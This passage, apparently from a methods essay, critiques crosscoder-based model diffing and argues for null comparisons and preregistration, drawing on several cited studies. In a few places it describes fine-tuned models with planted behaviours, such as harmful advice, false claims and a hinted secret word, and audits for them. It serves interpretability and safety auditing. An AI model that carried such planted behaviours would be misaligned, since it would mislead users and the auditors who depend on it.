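Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the base model and 1.2 to the fine-tuned one, and the crosscoder reconstructs it as 1.1 in both. The reconstruction error is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, and the delta loss is 0.2², or 0.04. The team multiplied the delta loss by 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstruction worse, so in this example the delta loss raises the total loss by only 1%. None of their experiments removed only the delta loss, so how much it helps is unclear.

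The training text may matter more. The team generated answers to half of 200,000 prompts with the base model and to the other half with the fine-tuned model, then ran both models on all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers should contain more of the planted behavior, which gives the crosscoder more text on which the two models differ.

### Llama compared with an exact copy

The team ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a null comparison. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and the paper concludes that the method doesn't produce false differences.

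As with the Gemma crosscoder, identical copies are too easy a test to support that conclusion. On the same text, b − a is exactly zero, so the delta loss pushes each latent's two directions together. Two fine-tuning runs with different seeds would differ a little on most texts, and the delta loss would reward latents that represent those differences. A test on identical copies doesn't measure how far the norms would move from 0.5 for two such runs.

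Even the small spread in the null comparison must come from the procedure. The two decoders may have started from different weights. The training mix also included unpaired activations, so a and b may sometimes have come from different texts.

The missing information matters because the norms in real comparisons are also close to 0.5. For runs on two kinds of fine-tuned model, the paper gives the most extreme norm as "52.5", presumably a percentage, and describes it as comparable to the main results. A norm of 0.525 means that one direction is about 11% longer than the other, while the largest difference for the identical copies was about 3%. Ordinary training noise might explain the gap between 3% and 11%.

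The relative norm also doesn't measure the angle between a latent's two directions. In the same runs, the cosine similarity between them was typically around 0.2, so many latents had directions of similar length that pointed very different ways in two models that were nearly the same. The paper doesn't report this similarity for the identical copies. If it was also around 0.2 there, the mismatch would be a product of the method.

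Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, ran a similar null comparison with 12 crosscoders. When both sides were the same base model, Qwen3-4B, none had latents that scored as specific to one side. Comparing Qwen3-4B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on math did produce such latents, and they reappeared with other seeds. But when Fujisawa and Kondo removed them in 100 paired tests, they couldn't detect a more specific effect on the math task than from a random change of the same size, though 100 tests could miss a small effect. These latents had passed both the identical-copy test and the seed test, yet there was no sign that they explained what the model had learned.

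### Misses counted as false positives

*Delta-Crosscoder* tested ten fine-tuned models. Six of them, three from Llama and three from Qwen, were trained on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. Two others repeated false claims, one hinted at a secret word without revealing it, and one had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. The paper reports "0% method-level false positives" on these ten.

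| Method | Models with at least one confirmed latent | "False positives" in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 | 0% |
| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 of 10 | 40% |
| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 4 of 10 | 60% |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 of 10 | 60% |

The paper counts a false positive whenever a method finds no latent that steering confirms as a cause of the planted behavior. Statisticians would call that a miss. Under the paper's definition, a method that flagged every latent in the dictionary could score 0%, and one that flagged nothing would score 100%. (The third row may also be wrong, since another passage lists five successes for that method.)

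Delta-Crosscoder found the planted behavior in all ten tests. This 0% miss rate is good evidence that it rarely misses one, although the result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26%. That upper limit assumes the tests are independent, but six of them are variations on one experiment.

The results for individual latents are less favorable. For each model, the team tested the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms. The paper reports that in most cases only the top one affected the planted behavior. "Most" of ten models means at least six, so at least 12 of the 30 candidates (40%) had no clear effect. Some of those may still represent real changes in the activations that don't affect behavior. An auditor could also easily tolerate a 40% failure rate on a list of only three candidates per model.

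A successful steering test doesn't show that a latent belongs to only one model. The original Llama had never seen the false documents, but when the team strengthened the baking latent in it, the model agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Strengthening another latent made both the original and the fine-tuned models refuse harmless requests, and an ordinary refusal latent from any chat model might do the same.

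The number of confirmed latents depends on the size of the dictionary, so it is not a count of differences either. Increasing the dictionary from about 18,000 latents to about 114,000 raised the number that controlled the planted behavior from one or two to about six. The team suggests that the larger dictionary split the same change into finer parts.

### Latents reserved for one model

Delta-Crosscoder compares a model with its fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) for models with different architectures, such as Llama and Qwen. They divide the dictionary into three parts before training. In the main Llama–Qwen comparison, 5% of the 131,072 latents could represent only Llama's activations, another 5% only Qwen's, and the rest were shared. A latent reserved for one model has a direction of length zero in the other, so its relative norm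 is 0 or 1 from the start.

The number of exclusive latents is therefore a setting, so a DFC trained on two identical copies of a model would also have about 13,100 of them. Some might never activate, but a latent that activates and has a clear meaning isn't necessarily exclusive to one model. In the real comparison, 5,129 of Qwen's reserved latents and 4,133 of Llama's were active and had accurate descriptions, but this isn't evidence that the models differ in more than 9,000 ways.

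If the shared part of the dictionary is too small for all the concepts the models share, the crosscoder can represent a leftover concept with two latents, one reserved for each model. This takes two activations instead of one, but the error may still be lower than if the concept were left out. The result would look like the latent decoupling in the Gemma crosscoder.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found that the latents reserved for Llama and those reserved for Qwen both included ones for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. The two models also refused such requests in similar ways. These pairs of latents may be false differences, or the models may produce the same behavior through different internal mechanisms.

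Some of the findings also depended on the crosscoder's training seed and on how many latents were reserved:

| Topic of the latent | Three seeds, 5% reserved per model | One run, 3% | One run, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | 3 of 3 | found | found |
| American exceptionalism | 2 of 3 | found | found |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | 2 of 3 | found | not found |
| Hong Kong's status | 2 of 3 | not found | not found |
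| Taiwan's status | 2 of 3 | not found | not found |
| Origins of COVID-19 | 1 of 3 | not found | not found |

Anthropic cites the first two rows, five out of five and four out of five, as a sign of reasonably consistent findings. But the matching was loose. In the first row, one seed's latent responded to Chinese human rights issues and dissent, while another's responded to authoritarian governments more generally. All these runs also compared the same two models, so they show that a DFC tends to learn such a latent for Qwen, but not that Llama lacks an equivalent.

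### Artificial activations with 102 exclusive concepts

To measure errors directly, Jiralerspong and Bricken built two artificial "models" from known concepts:

1. Draw 2,048 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, one per concept. Give 1,946 of them to both models and 51 to each model alone, for a total of 102 exclusive concepts.
2. Apply the same random linear transformation, plus a constant shift, to all of model B's directions, to imitate a different architecture.
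3. For each data point, activate a few concepts at random strengths and add up their directions in each model.
4. Train a crosscoder on 800 million such pairs, and count a concept as found if some latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

The results are averages over five seeds. The DFC found more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also usually had a higher false-positive rate. The paper plots both rates but doesn't give the numbers in the text.

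All three designs learned concepts exclusive to one model later in training than shared ones. The delay was shorter for the DFC, but stopping training early for any of them would make the models look more alike than they are.

Some of the false positives, latents wrongly classed as exclusive to one model, represented a shared concept, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken expect the second kind to be easier to catch in real models, because a latent without a consistent meaning is hard to describe accurately. A latent for a shared concept can be described accurately even when it is wrongly classed as exclusive.

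Reserving too many latents guarantees errors. If a dictionary of 2,048 latents reserves 5% for each model, each gets about 102. Each model has only 51 exclusive concepts, so at least 51 of its reserved latents must duplicate another latent, represent a shared concept or represent nothing. Reserving too few doesn't leave enough for the exclusive concepts, as the 1% run shows. Nobody knows how many to reserve for real models.

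### How many flags would be false

Jiralerspong and Bricken define their false-positive rate as the fraction of latents classed as exclusive that are misclassified. The term usually means the fraction of shared concepts that a method wrongly flags as exclusive. The two rates can differ greatly when exclusive concepts are rare.

Take a made-up method that flags 80% of the exclusive concepts and wrongly flags 5% of the shared ones. With the numbers from the artificial test,

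true flags = 0.80 × 102 ≈ 82,

false flags = 0.05 × 1,946 ≈ 97.

So 97 of 179 flags, or 54%, are false, even though the method is right about 95% of the shared concepts. The share depends heavily on how many real differences there are:

| Exclusive concepts, out of 2,048 | Shared concepts wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 5% | 82 | 97 | 54% |
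| 102 | 1% | 82 | 19 | 19% |
| 10 | 5% | 8 | 102 | 93% |
| 10 | 1% | 8 | 20 | 72% |

The first row mostly supports Jiralerspong and Bricken's view that a safety audit should accept extra false alarms and remove them later by steering. An auditor would check 179 concepts instead of 2,048, and nearly half would be real differences, compared with 5% of the full list. The argument is weaker for similar models, such as consecutive releases. These are probably closer to the third row, where an auditor would check about 14 flags for every real difference.

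It also depends on how good the second check is. If steering confirmed 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones in the first row, it would leave 73 true and 10 false, so only 12% of the remaining flags would be false. But this assumes that steering doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the crosscoder.

The real comparison needed much more filtering. Claude read the descriptions of the exclusive latents and flagged 602 as potentially harmful or otherwise concerning, most of them about general safety topics. Jiralerspong and Bricken present five as having a clear meaning and a clear steering effect, but they don't claim the rest are all false.

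### Translating a latent with a linear map

As a check that doesn't use the crosscoder's dictionary, Jiralerspong and Bricken tried to transfer latents directly from one model to the other:

1. Train a linear map, plus a constant, to predict one model's activations from the other's on the same text.
2. Use the map to translate a latent's direction into the other model's activation space.
3. Steer each model with its own version of the direction, at increasing strengths, on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
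4. Ask Claude to rate the similarity of the two models' behavior from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the translated direction had a completely different effect. For each design, the team sampled 500 latents from each category and dropped those without a clear meaning or steering effect. Scores of 5 were more common among the DFC's reserved latents than among the standard crosscoder's latents with the most extreme norms, many of which scored 1. Shared latents scored almost the same in both designs. This is some evidence that the DFC's reserved latents are harder to transfer, and so more specific to one model.

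But a latent can also score 5 because the map is poor. *SharedSAE* (2026) tested linear maps between the activations of four language models. On average, the maps explained 61% of the variance in the target model's activations, while a dictionary shared by all four models explained 73%. The dictionary did better for all 12 combinations of source and target, so the models share something that a linear map doesn't capture.

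This can go wrong. In one published example, a Llama latent for floating islands scored 5. Strengthening it made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while Qwen started repeating "the user is the user". Qwen's output had broken down, which is weak evidence that it has no direction for islands. Other latents that scored 5 responded to topics both models presumably know about: hiking trails and winter storms in Llama, and leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen.

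The formula for translating a direction may also contain an error. It includes the map's constant, which should cancel because steering changes an activation and the constant is the same before and after the change. If the code follows the formula, every translated latent pushes the target model in the same extra direction. That could be why Qwen starts repeating phrases about "the user" in three of the five published examples, although strong steering often makes models repetitive.

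The same uncertainty affects comparisons with a fine-tuned model. Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can rotate a concept's direction, and that dictionary methods can't yet distinguish a rotated concept from a new one.

The Communist Party latent has better support than its score of 5. Across 30 prompts about China, strengthening it made Qwen's answers more favorable to the party's positions, and suppressing it made them less so. Steering the latent had almost no effect on Llama, but a bad translation of the latent could also explain that. A researcher could confirm a difference in behavior by asking both models the same questions without steering either. This needs no map, and it works for any latent whose description predicts a specific behavior.

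### Three kinds of null pair

Identical copies are the easiest null comparison for a method to pass. Two harder ones test stronger claims.

| Null pair | What differs between the models | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Nothing | The method doesn't create differences by itself |
| Re-seeded copies | The random choices made in training | The difference is larger than a rerun of the recipe would produce |
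| A model before and after a harmless fine-tune of similar size | Ordinary training, without the content of interest | The specific training content caused the difference |

For a fine-tuned model, re-seeding can mean repeating only the fine-tuning, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos did. For a comparison like Llama and Qwen, the null pair would be two models trained from scratch with different seeds. A DFC would work on that pair, but the delta loss wouldn't, because it subtracts activations whose positions don't correspond.

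A harmless fine-tune used as a control should match the real one as closely as possible. For example, *Delta-Crosscoder* used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each to plant false baking advice. A good control would be a model trained on 40,000 similar documents with correct advice. The latent that *Delta-Crosscoder* found responds most strongly to words such as "cake", "butter" and "temperature". If the control produced the same latent, that latent would represent the topic of baking rather than the false claims. The control should also change the activations by about as much as the real fine-tune, since a model that barely changed would be too easy a test.

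For each null pair, the researcher records the result that would support a claim in the real comparison. For Delta-Crosscoder, this could be the highest relative norm. For a DFC, where the norms are fixed, it could be the number of latents that pass all the later checks. As with random networks, reaching a p-value of 0.05 would take at least 19 null runs.

*ChronoLens* (2026) already includes a null crosscoder, though it compares languages and historical periods instead of two models. The null crosscoder uses the same data, dictionary size and training procedure as the real one, because specific latents can appear even when there is no systematic difference. A positive result requires, among other things, at least twice as many specific latents as in the null. This is a fairly weak standard. If the null has 100 specific latents and the real crosscoder has 200, half of the 200 could be false.

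Apparently no one has published a crosscoder comparison of two copies of a model trained with different random seeds, so the false-alarm rate for such pairs is unknown. Computing time shouldn't be the main obstacle. For each pair of models, Jiralerspong and Bricken collected the activations in about a day on three H100 graphics processors, then trained each crosscoder in about a day on one. The small re-seeded models that van der Wal and colleagues trained would need less time.

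## Fixing the analysis before comparing the models

A null comparison gives the right error rate only if the researcher analyzes the null pair and the real pair in the same way. This condition fails if the researcher tries several analyses on the real pair and reports the one that showed a difference. Preregistration is meant to prevent that. Before collecting data, the researcher writes down the hypotheses, method and decision rule, and deposits them with a service that records the date.

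### Sixty ways to compare two models

Suppose a researcher compares two models and can choose among five layers, four thresholds and three ways of summarizing the activations over a text. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 analyses. If the models don't differ and the analyses are independent, the chance of at least one false difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

The real chance is lower because all 60 analyses use the same texts and neighboring layers contain much the same information. A fluke in layer 12 will usually affect layer 13 too. The table assumes that the results follow a bell curve and that every pair of analyses is equally correlated.

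| Correlation | Chance of at least one false result | Average number of false results when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 15 |
| 1 | 5% | 60 |

When analyses are correlated, false results are rarer, but several tend to occur together. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* reports this pattern in genetic data. More than 95% of the datasets gave no false findings after correction, but in some of the others, up to 20% of the features tested were false findings. A researcher who sees the same difference in 15 of 60 analyses may take the agreement as confirmation, even though one fluke could have produced all 15.

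The researcher doesn't even have to run all 60. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarizes the "garden of forking paths" argument that a p-value can be invalid after a single test if the researcher chose it after seeing the data, because different data would have led to a different test.

With language models, trying another analysis takes seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether models' estimates drift toward a number mentioned beforehand, an effect called anchoring. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong shifts away from the number.

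*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied only the analysis. The model was always GPT-2 small, and the task was always to work out which person in a sentence receives something. Mahale used 15,840 combinations of published settings to search for the circuit, the set of internal connections that produces this behavior. About half of the combinations (7,561) yielded a claim about the circuit's size and location, and two such claims disagreed 73% of the time. The most common claim was that the behavior is located in early layers, and the next most common was that it is located in late layers.

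If two analysts studied identical copies of GPT-2, each with settings drawn at random from those 7,561, they would therefore report a false difference 73% of the time. Using the same settings for both copies would remove this error, but someone could still choose the settings that make two *different* models look most different.

### A plan that changed after the first run

*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) compared several designs of small neural network. The networks classified points whose labels alternate around a ring, in a pattern that repeats n times per turn. An ordinary network has to learn this symmetry from examples, but an *equivariant* network has it built in because it averages its output over n rotated copies of each point. In theory, the equivariant network needs about n times fewer examples.

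For seven values of n, Adly found the smallest training set with which at least three of five seeds reached 80% accuracy. At n = 12, the ordinary network needed 6,400 examples and the equivariant one 400. The headline figure is the slope of

log₂(examples for the ordinary network / examples for the equivariant network)

against log₂(n). A slope of 1 means that doubling n doubles the advantage, as the theory predicts.

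Adly's design document fixed the network designs, training-set sizes, seeds, accuracy target, stopping rule and correction for three planned tests. It also gave each possible outcome a label, such as SIGNAL for a real advantage. But Adly never deposited the plan with a registry. A published hash (a short code computed from the configuration file) shows that the released configuration matches the data but, as Adly acknowledges, not that the configuration came before the data.

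The plan's main measure was also unsuitable. The plan predicted that the equivariant network would need fewer examples as n grew, with a slope of −1, but the task gets harder with larger n, and the slope was +0.62. Adly then switched to the ratio, which cancels the extra difficulty if it affects both networks equally. Because of this switch, Adly calls the study exploratory.

The code was changed twice after the first run. In one change, Adly reset the seed just before creating each network, because a network's initial weights had depended on whatever the program had done beforehand. This moved the headline figure from 1.21 to 1.28. The change is easy to accept as a correction because the reason for it has nothing to do with the result. It also moved the figure slightly away from the predicted 1.0, and by much less than the uncertainty (the 95% interval was 0.92 to 2.05).

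The change to the decision rule is harder to accept. The original rule compared the equivariant network's interval with the interval for a control network, which averages over rotations by the wrong angle. The control network's interval ran from −1.93 to 1.48 and overlapped the equivariant network's, so the program returned AMBIGUOUS. Adly replaced this rule with one based on an interval for the difference between the two slopes. That interval ran from 0.79 to 3.26, and the program returned SIGNAL.

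Adly describes this as a fix to the test's logic, and statistically it is one. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, and a paired comparison is usually better, including for benchmark questions. But Adly replaced the rule after it had failed to confirm the hypothesis, and would probably have kept it if it had returned SIGNAL. The paper justifies the change by calling the data "clearly a signal", which is the conclusion the rule was supposed to test.

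The new rule also gave an unwelcome result when 30% of the training labels were corrupted, classifying the advantage as one that any constraint on the network would give. Adly attributes this to having too few data points. That may be right, but a rule offers little protection if the researcher can set aside its results.

New data could settle whether SIGNAL was correct. In a smaller replication with fresh seeds, the headline figure was 0.47, with an interval from −0.38 to 1.33. A run with more closely spaced training-set sizes gave −0.82, with an interval from −4.82 to 1.71. Neither result confirms the advantage, but both are too imprecise to rule it out. The wrong-angle control again did worse than the ordinary network, but Adly gives no interval for the difference between the control and the equivariant network in the replication.

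The replication's result also depended heavily on the accuracy target. With a target of 70%, the figure was 0.96 and its interval excluded zero. With a target of 85%, it was 0.14 and the interval included zero. Someone free to choose the target after seeing the results could have reported either close agreement with theory or almost no effect.

A planned comparison can also be unfair. Another of Adly's planned controls trained an ordinary network on all n rotated copies of each point but tested it on only one. The network never reached 80% accuracy for n of 3 or more, which suggested that the built-in design was better than extra data. When Adly let this control average over the rotated copies during testing as well, its accuracy matched the equivariant network's exactly throughout training, so the difference had come from the test procedure.

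### What to write down

Suppose a developer fine-tunes model A on customer-service conversations to make model B, and wants to know whether this changed A in ways that ordinary fine-tuning would not. A crosscoder suggests differences, and a judge that doesn't know which model is which checks them against the models' answers. A preregistration could contain these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
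| Pair | A and B, by exact version |
| Null comparison | A and each of 19 copies of A fine-tuned on ordinary text of similar length |
| Seeds | 1 to 20, one for each fine-tuned model and its crosscoder |
| Layers | The middle layer only |
| Selection rule | The three latents with the highest relative norm, described by a named model with a fixed prompt |
| Held-out prompts | 2,000 prompts that nobody runs until the descriptions are final |
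| Threshold | B's most accurate description scores higher than the most accurate one from every null copy |
| No difference | The 95% interval for the accuracy of each of B's descriptions lies between 45% and 55% |

If B were another ordinary copy, it would rank first among the 20 only 5% of the time. If B meets neither of the last two conditions, the result is inconclusive.

Vaccaro's template also calls for the full text of every prompt, the rule for unusable answers and the history of any pilot tests. The pilot history matters because a researcher who tried fifteen prompts before registering one may have picked the one that gave the expected result. For models with different numbers of layers, the plan can fix the relative depth at which to compare them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) used the middle and last layers.

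Researchers can still depart from a plan if they say so. *Propensity Inference* (2026) dropped three models that turned out to be too expensive and changed two analyses. It lists each departure and reports that the changes to the analyses barely affected the results.

### A preregistered comparison of two language models

*Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (Nicolaysen, 2026) examines whether Borealis 2 gives outdated legal figures more often than Google's Gemma 4. Borealis 2 is a version of Gemma 4 that the National Library of Norway trained further. Nicolaysen chose the model versions, 503 questions, the scoring program and the test in advance, and published the plan nine minutes before the first run. Gemma had already answered the same questions in an earlier study, though with different settings.

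Both models gave a usable answer to 411 questions. Only Borealis's answer was outdated on 10 of them, and only Gemma's on 11, a difference of −0.2 points with an interval from −2.7 to 2.5. The plan defined "no effect of interest" as an interval entirely within ±10 points, and this result met that definition.

A ten-point margin is very generous here because only 5.6% of each model's usable answers were outdated. Borealis's rate could have nearly tripled and still been within the margin. The measured interval is more informative, but it is still consistent with a rate almost 50% higher or lower.

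The plan also specified a correction for the secondary measures. Four of the five testable measures had p-values below 0.05, but only one remained significant after the correction. That measure was how often a model gave a figure that took effect only after the question's date. Gemma alone did so 31 times, and Borealis alone did so 4 times. Without the correction, Nicolaysen could have reported three more differences, including that Gemma was correct more often (p = 0.049).

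### Does preregistration reduce false results?

The best-known evidence comes from psychology. Reviewers accept a registered report based on its plan, before any results exist. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 44% of 71 registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. The 96% is implausibly high, because even if every hypothesis were true, studies with the usual target of an 80% chance of detecting an effect would succeed only 80% of the time.

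Scheel and colleagues think less selective publication and fewer false positives are plausible reasons for the gap. But researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses. The format also guarantees publication whatever the result, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of preregistration alone.

Workshops at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, tried the same format in 2020 and 2021. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) argues that the format is hard to adopt widely because it needs teams of qualified reviewers. The paper proposes a two-part form that researchers can simply timestamp, completing one part before training a model and the other before testing it.

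Six PhD students tried the form on a prediction task. One came to prefer a different way of filling in missing data but kept to the one they had registered. But when Hofman and colleagues asked the students what they would do if the test score were disappointing, three described going back to the test data, which could make the final score too optimistic. A form evidently doesn't help much if its users don't understand the reason for it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the form reduced errors.

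Preregistration is also harder to enforce with language models, because a researcher can secretly run the analysis on a public model before registering it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to run the analysis on the next suitable model a developer releases. They tested 11 combinations of prompt and settings on two tasks with no real effect to find. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on the other. In their own preregistered run, the false effect did not recur in 6 of 7 cases.

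Chance may explain much of this failure to repeat. The second task asked which of two days' food had fewer calories, and choosing the later day for at least 53 of 100 people counted as a false effect. A model that guessed would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so a lucky result would fail to repeat 69% of the time even if the model stayed the same, compared with the measured rate of 73%. Registering the analysis in advance still suits developers who compare each release with the one before, since they can do it before the new model exists.

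Some preregistered studies of models' internals report failure. *Before the Choice* (2026) tested a probe that had to pick the right one of six candidates in both versions of a situation. The probe succeeded in 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's observed choice succeeded in 19.5%. The plan required the probe to beat four baselines, but it beat only one, so the paper reports the hypothesis as "not met". Without the plan, the researchers could have reported only the baseline that the probe beat.

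### Looking for differences nobody has thought of

The main objection to preregistration is that model diffing exists to find changes nobody has predicted, so there is no hypothesis to register. Researchers have had a similar dispute about language research in general. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) cites van Miltenburg and colleagues as urging preregistration in that field, and Søgaard and colleagues as questioning whether it suits exploratory work.

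A researcher can fix the procedure without knowing what the results will be. Hofman and colleagues note that a plan can specify how to select a model's input variables instead of naming them. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent has to work out what a model was fine-tuned for. Its instructions set the evidence it may use, the number of questions it may ask the models and the form of its answer, which has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. A researcher could register all of these instructions in advance.

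The resulting description is then a hypothesis to test on new data. Li and Ni used new prompt wordings for this, and Kempf and colleagues used 500 unseen prompts. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, did the same with models' internals, studying how five models come to write a wrong plus or minus sign in a calculation. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, a direction in the activations and the pass marks, then tested those choices unchanged on 2,253 new cases. Of 29 planned checks, 23 passed, and the paper reports the six that failed.

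They found that subtracting the chosen direction reversed 13 of 14 held-out errors of one type in Llama-3.3-70B but almost none in Phi-4. Both models determine the sign in their last layers, so comparing only where the decision happens would not have revealed this difference.

Claims about the training recipe or data still need held-out prompts and either re-seeded copies or a harmless fine-tune. A fixed procedure can also miss changes, such as one in a layer the plan left out. Researchers can keep exploring after the planned analysis, as long as they label what they find as exploratory and test it on prompts they haven't used.
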